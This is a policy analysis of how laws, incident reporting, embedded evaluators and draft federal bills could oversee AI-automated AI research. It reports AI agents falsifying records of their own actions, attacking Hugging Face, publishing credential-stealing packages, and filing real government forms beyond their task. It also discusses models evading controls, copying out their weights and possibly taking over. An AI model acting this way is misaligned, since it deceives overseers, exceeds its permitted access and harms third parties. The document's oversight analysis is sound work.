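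The European position is harder to state because the act's exemptions may cover models used only inside a company. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* quotes the main duty, which includes risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the EU market. Its preamble adds that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market if those processes are "not essential" for providing a product or service to others. A developer could argue that its research agents meet this test because they serve no customer, though the Commission could reply that a future chatbot depends on them.

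The EU code requires more useful disclosures than either American law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider as sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model they release, describing how they have used it, including to develop other models. An honest report on Claude would therefore state that it writes code for its successors. But the AI Office would normally learn this around the time of release, signatories don't have to report what percentage of the code a model wrote, and a model used only inside the company might need no report.

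### When a loss of control has to be reported

A developer might also have to disclose automated research after a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth does not require anyone to be harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

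The July attack on Hugging Face fits none of the first three categories of incident, since nobody died or was hurt and no catastrophe followed. It might fit the fourth, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own actions, and OpenAI had set out to test hacking, not deception. But it would qualify only if OpenAI judged that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and if the research model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That model's training compute is not public. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded in an August 2026 report that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

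Smaller failures are even further from meeting the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic told the government about them, but SB 53 is unlikely to have required it to.

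The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examined the same question for Europe in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Under the act, a serious incident is one that leads to any of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition before they added general-purpose models to the act. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

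The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines and the code both include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and models that copy out their own parameters. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty exists to keep regulators informed of systemic risks. LawAI also thinks the wording covers models that carry out attacks as well as those that are attacked. About 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and 700 joined the attack, which helps show that the breach was serious.

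It is still unclear whether the act applied to the models, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. LawAI argues that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, during the incident. Sol's involvement could bring the incident under the act, and a useful report would then have to cover the research model too.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. LawAI says OpenAI did not report that in May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. If the unreleased model had acted alone in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report that to the EU either. A company whose research agents all run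 on unreleased models could make the same argument.

LawAI proposes extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where people who report a mistake can escape punishment for it. That could lead to more reports of small failures, but it would weaken the penalty for failures.

### What companies could be made to measure

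Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, started from the scientists' statement that AI should not improve itself without human approval and asked what a company would have to do in practice. They propose four safeguards for when agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- The developer's staff keep a thorough understanding of how the company trains and tests its models, at least where safety depends on it.
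- The developer monitors its agents for serious misuse of compute, such as starting an unauthorized training run.
- The developer quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
- The developer secures its critical software against theft by insiders and outsiders.

The first safeguard would require some test of what staff understand, such as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues later proposed. The second would require a company to record which agent started each job and who authorized it. The third, unlike the transparency reports, would cover a model before its release. But it depends on the company recognizing a danger, so a company that saw none could automate all its research and report nothing.

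The Institute for Progress lists measurements that would reveal automation directly. Companies would track changes in their number of human researchers and their use of AI, and compare the compute used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. They would also record how often people review each kind of task and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. The list includes researchers' impressions, which are weak evidence but might reveal a change before benchmarks do.

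However, the Institute wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily. It recommends legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies could therefore withhold the figures that would best answer the question, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study. The Institute argues that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. The same argument would support a legal duty to report the figures, at least confidentially to the government.

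Among the bills in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 comes closest to imposing such a duty. It would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". That condition could exclude most of what companies do now, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents generally do research that people have asked them to do.

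The government also needs people who can understand the reports. The Institute proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the companies. The center would advise senior officials directly, and the White House would make clear that Commerce leads on frontier AI. Intelligence agencies would track Chinese developers, which may never file reports under the California or New York laws.

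The center would also draft initially nonbinding guidelines on how much risk from automated research is unacceptable and how much human oversight such research needs. In the Institute's version of pacing, a company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research or to serving customers. Writing the guidelines early would give officials a plan if capabilities suddenly began growing much faster.

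Recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18 would give California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that companies would report their compute use quarterly, that the cap would limit the share of a company's compute spent on AI-run research, and that companies would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt no one.

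The quarterly compute report would answer the question most directly of all these proposals, if the law defines the share of compute going to automated research well. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its research agents run on 3,000 of them and launch experiments on another 30,000. The share is 3% if only the agents count and 33% if their experiments count too. A company near a cap would choose the first figure, and Wiblin warns that companies could also relabel the work. Quarterly reports might also be too infrequent, because a developer that needed only 30 days to build a model could go through three generations between reports.

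LawAI recommends that the incident rules be fixed to list events a company can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or attacking another company's computers. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would also report every quarter on the risks of automated AI research. A California incident report now needs only a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a technical investigation, and LawAI would let the office demand records and testimony.

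California will not have any of these measures soon. Wiblin notes that a law passed in the ordinary way next year would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement did not mention the cap.

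### Low cost, and compliance on paper

The argument for disclosure is that it burdens developers little if the danger turns out to be small. They spend staff time collecting figures, but they don't have to stop a training run or wait for a license. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to provide evidence for a better decision later. Even so, the report identifies recursive self-improvement as a challenge that California still has to address.

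Companies object less to disclosure than to other rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonized rules on transparency and accountability. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) reports that the Trump White House ordered officials to look for state laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A duty to report compute should be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than SB 53's duty to summarize judgments about catastrophic risk.

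Critics say companies can satisfy these laws with paperwork alone. A developer in California writes its own framework, assesses its own models and decides which trade secrets to redact from what it publishes. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. Anthropic already keeps its working policy in a separate document from its California framework. New York requires a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail", which may help if the new office insists on that detail.

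The fines are also small. For the smallest company California counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would risk the same $1 million per violation in California but up to $1.5 billion in Europe. A state fine would cost less than many training runs, though it might still embarrass a company about to sell shares.

Having outsiders check the reports would do more than raising the fines. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of two California auditing laws that Newsom signed in September, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The other law sets up a way to certify independent organizations to assess models for safety risks. But the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state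 until May 1, 2027 just to publish the application criteria for these organizations. The order asks only for advice on whether to require the organizations to verify companies' safety filings.

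## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outsiders check their work, though no law requires it. Both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has since given that access to six people from METR, while OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organizations.

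### What an insider can see

An evaluator with access to an AI company's systems can pick a change to the training code, find the agent that wrote it, read the agent's instructions, and ask the engineer who approved the change what it does. The same records could show whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day waiting period. Chip counts from a cloud provider and totals published by a company don't show an outsider which model did a particular piece of research or whether anybody checked it.

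Evaluators working inside a company can also study models that the public can't see. METR's study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Adding the newest internal models raises the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It also makes untenable the argument, which Zvi says someone could make from the released models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

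### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Six METR staff have desks and company hardware at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share that information when a question really depends on it. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

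Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a specific question:

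- Apollo Research, a safety lab, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
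- Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is to measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, or whether people review it.

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but not a finding it merely dislikes, and it can ask assessors to delay publication.

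Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction for anyone worried about automated AI research.

These terms are still better than those of a three-week pilot last summer, in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

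### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but says the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is legal power. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The agency can then fine the bank, remove its executives, or order it to stop an unsafe practice.

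| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Examiners at a national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | What each agreed question requires | All of the bank's affairs |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Limited; Apollo needs approved contacts | Can question staff under oath |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions and requests for delay | Reports normally stay confidential |
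| Pay | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | Banks must pay fees to the regulator |
| What keeps them there | Anthropic's promise | Agreements, some lasting only weeks or months | Federal law |

A bank can't turn its examiners away, but no law would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from letting an arrangement with outside evaluators lapse after an embarrassing report. Banks can also show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, so they have less reason to withhold such documents.

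Unlike bank examiners, METR is free to tell the public what it found. It needs that freedom because it can't order Anthropic to do anything. Redactions therefore hurt METR more than they would hurt a regulator, which could read the whole file and act on it without having to convince anyone outside.

Even examiners with legal power may act too late. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

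### Auditing whether people understand the work

A log can show that an engineer approved an agent's code, but not that the engineer understood it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which staff must explain AI-written work without help from AI, are meant to fill this gap. They would work like this:

1. The auditor chooses a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method. It counts as one contribution even if hundreds of agents worked on it. Some choices are random, and others follow warning signs, such as very little human review.
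2. The auditor studies the code, the experiments and the records of decisions without telling the team.
3. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, so that nobody has time to cram.
4. The auditor asks what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. The team can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or answer questions.
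5. The auditor grades what the team understood when it approved the work, and team members must say if they learned an answer later.

The follow-up questions matter most. A researcher might correctly explain that a new filter removes duplicate documents from the training data, but not know what it does with documents it can't read. If an agent wrote the filter and nobody asked about this, the next model could be missing a large part of its training data.

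A team fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then stop the work and hold back any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until the auditor has verified that the team has closed the gap. Smaller problems lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing them. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company should not punish individuals for a bad grade, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

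The auditor can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of changes would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and a 99% chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a company-wide loss of understanding than at finding the one badly understood change that causes an accident.

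Bodkin and colleagues' own evidence comes from open-source AI projects on GitHub, where programmers submit changes for others to review. Between early 2024 and the three quarters up to June 2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

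This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. Among changes where the researchers detected no AI, the share that got any human review held at about 80%. AI-written changes got less review, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Open-source projects also differ from frontier companies, which have not published comparable figures on human understanding.

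Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months but take only around 150 hours of the company's staff time. At Anthropic, two auditors would be a third of METR's embedded team. The pilot would not stop any work, so it could test whether auditors agree on grades but not whether a company would hold back an important model because its staff had failed an oral exam. Under the full scheme, the company's leadership would still make that decision unless a law took it away from them.

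### What METR has found so far

METR has examined Anthropic's claims about automated research twice this year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

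The second examination, published in November, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is close to a line Anthropic had drawn for itself, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said its models had not reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not describing an official finding, wrote that from her reading of the study they already had. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

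METR's estimate is so uncertain that outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

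The study began well before the embedded program and was separate from it, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But it gives readers a good idea of what to expect from an embedded evaluator's report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely give their main conclusions about risk, and a table lists which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

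### Small teams that depend on their hosts

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic has about 30,000 research and engineering agents, or about 5,000 per evaluator. Sampling helps only if the evaluators have time to follow up on what they find.

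Critics of OpenAI's agreements with its assessors worry more about access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise that makes it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi, who welcomes the choice of assessors, adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

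OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are a reasonable defense of a first attempt, but not an explanation of why OpenAI made a much stronger promise two months earlier.

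The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator would struggle to do its job without this access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it isn't paid. METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it so far.

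A law like the ones Amodei and Khanna propose could remove much of this dependence. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually require comprehension audits by accredited outsiders. They consider mandatory audits a strong protection against conflicts of interest when the company can't pick its auditor. Under Khanna's proposal, auditors would report to an agency that could act on their findings.

Reporting to an agency would also ease the dispute over redactions, because the regulator could read the full report while the public got a redacted one. McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is a reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that must hold them in confidence. Companies would still worry about leaks, with some reason. METR reported two security incidents of its own this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public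 models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Finding enough qualified people would take longer than passing a law, and the companies are currently better able to pay them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business will also evaluate Claude, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, almost five times the minimum budget that the Institute for Progress wants for the government's AI testing office. Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI. A compulsory fee on frontier developers, like the one national banks pay, could fund evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay directly.

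## Voluntary federal review and Anthropic's draft bill

No federal law requires an AI company to let outside evaluators examine its models or to show the government a model before using it. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to submit models for review, and in September six technology companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their safeguards. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October, that would turn some of these requests into legal requirements and let a judge stop a dangerous model.

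### What the order and the accord ask for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

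This section of the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. That limits the officials who carry out the order, but Congress could still create a license, and a later president could revoke the order.

The order doesn't mention automated AI research, and a model that stayed inside the company would never be reviewed, because the 30 days end with a release. A more detailed framework from August might come closer to covering internal use. The administration has not published it, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a company's employees would have limited access to a model during the review. A 30-day break from internal use would be about twice as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to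 launch, and by then a model could have been working on its successor for months.

Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems. They could apply to research agents as well as chatbots, but none of the four layers limits how much AI may do to build its successors.

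The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no other means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

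Despite this voluntary approach, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. This was the first time it had used such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled access to both models worldwide. Anthropic did not go to court over the controls, which the Commerce Department lifted on June 30, after nearly three weeks.

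### The case against mandatory restriction

Some opponents of mandatory rules doubt that officials know enough to write them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that standards written by officials would probably make AI development less safe. He also expects advances in AI to change what such standards can and should require.

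Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that rules on using AI are workable but rules on developing it are hard to enforce, because the methods are public, the chips are for sale, and training a model looks from outside like forecasting the weather. The last claim is too strong, given how well Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe recognized training on the one chip they tested. Koonin is more convincing when he argues that safety tests before release cannot cover the range of risks or keep up with the technology. He also predicts that restraint would not last politically, because doctors, farmers and many others would want the benefits of better AI.

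Others fear that voluntary review will become licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, say more neutrally that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A company may decline the review, but it has known since June that the government can still take a model off the market.

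A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. But industry influence can also weaken rules. Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

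The fear of political abuse is better supported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's models to shut down without a public explanation. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, which makes a political motive harder to rule out. However, the government forced the shutdown without a licensing law, and a statute that required written reasons and prompt court review could make such abuse harder.

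The accord relies on companies' own reasons to avoid disaster. It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns customers' trust. Trump has gone further, calling the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

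A developer has a lot to lose from a catastrophe, but it can't lose more than it owns, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. If it takes precautions that its competitors don't, it can also lose customers long before any disaster. The attack on Hugging Face happened even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

### Dean Ball's middle course

In early 2026, Ball wrote that automated AI research might at one extreme bring only noticeably better models every month or two, and at the other produce superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of starting in earnest. Given that uncertainty, he would let the companies set the standards. But he doesn't think the public should simply trust them, so he would have private experts verify that they follow their own safety plans. Federal agencies would oversee these verifiers, who could also report to the government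 on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security.

His model is the financial audit, which he estimates costs a public company less than 0.1% of its revenue on average. AI companies have no equivalent. OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself. Within a day of the model's release, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's disclosure law. No trusted institution could settle the dispute, so people argued about it online.

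Ball's plan would not need a new law, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed verification. He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He also says the plan could fail if verification costs too much for new companies, the industry captures the verifiers, or the work becomes a formality.

This kind of verifier could catch Anthropic using a new model for capability research on day 10 of its 14-day wait. But it could not require other developers to wait, and a company that promised very little would pass easily.

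### The path to a court order

Anthropic's draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could stop a model:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine the company and its models. The company may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result.
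2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

The judge could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that these conditions exclude AI-powered fraud and a model that might kill only a few people.

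The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has nearly the same harm thresholds as Anthropic's draft. Unlike the draft, it could let the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterward, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares the FRONTIER Act as introduced with Anthropic's draft.

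| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary, subject to court review |
| When the order takes effect | After the judge agrees | At once in an emergency, for up to 45 days at first |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce | Need a license from Commerce |
| Internal use | A judge can halt it | The secretary can halt it |
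| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | New duties barred |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier companies had. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. But he considered it weaker overall, mainly because its emergency power is limited and it gives an agency almost no authority to write rules. He was also surprised that evaluators would not need a license, because he expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. His comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

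Bullock suggests that the emergency power may be weak because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger one. Requiring the government to go to court first also resembles the strictest of the *Freedman* safeguards for licensing speech.

### A runaway loop in front of a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, faster self-improvement alone would not be grounds for stopping a model. In the June framework on which the bill is based, Anthropic (2026) named four categories of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify the other three. Only the first three are among the draft's grounds for a court order.

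Suppose a developer's agents begin training each new model with little human review, and each model takes 30 days to build. If evaluators reported every six months, the interval the June framework set for companies' own risk reports, the agents could finish six generations between reports. That is as many as Häggström supposed Anthropic had before it lost the ability to stop. Evaluators working continuously inside the company could notice much sooner, but the 72-hour deadline begins only when they complete an assessment, so a long investigation could delay the warning.

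The evaluator would then have to connect the research to one of the three listed dangers, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A chart showing that progress had doubled in speed would not be enough, because a judge could not tell from it when a model would escape or how many people it would hurt.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who read the draft, says that burden would be heavy because Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

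Imminence is the hardest part to prove in time. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A judge might well find that a danger 6 months away was not imminent, even if the judge believed him. By the time the danger was days away, the company's models might already have copied themselves to machines that no order could reach.

The draft would work better after a visible escape. If hundreds of agents had just attacked another company, as happened at Hugging Face, Commerce could argue that the next attack might do far more damage. The draft would also require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But a loop that stayed inside the company's data center and caused no incident could continue for months.

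A better option in the June framework would let an agency seek penalties when a company failed to publish required evaluations, or when an evaluator lacked enough time or access. The agency could ask a court to bar the company from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, without having to predict a death toll. Adding unreviewed AI work on frontier training to the grounds for penalties, and extending the bar to internal use, would let a court act on something evaluators could observe. The framework also suggested provisional orders that would lapse if a court did not uphold them, which would help in an emergency.

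### State laws and the federal override

The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would replace much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It could also affect California's September law on independent auditors, described in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), and Newsom's proposal to make companies report how much compute they use to automate AI research.

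Technology groups want one national standard because complying with different state laws is expensive. Bullock accepts that a federal law could be worth having, depending on its terms. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called an earlier House draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

Calvin's biggest concern is a provision that seems to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. This could affect self-improvement very soon, because the eight states suing OpenAI have asked the courts to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they will be aligned with human values. If a state court issued that order, Anthropic's draft bill might make it unenforceable.

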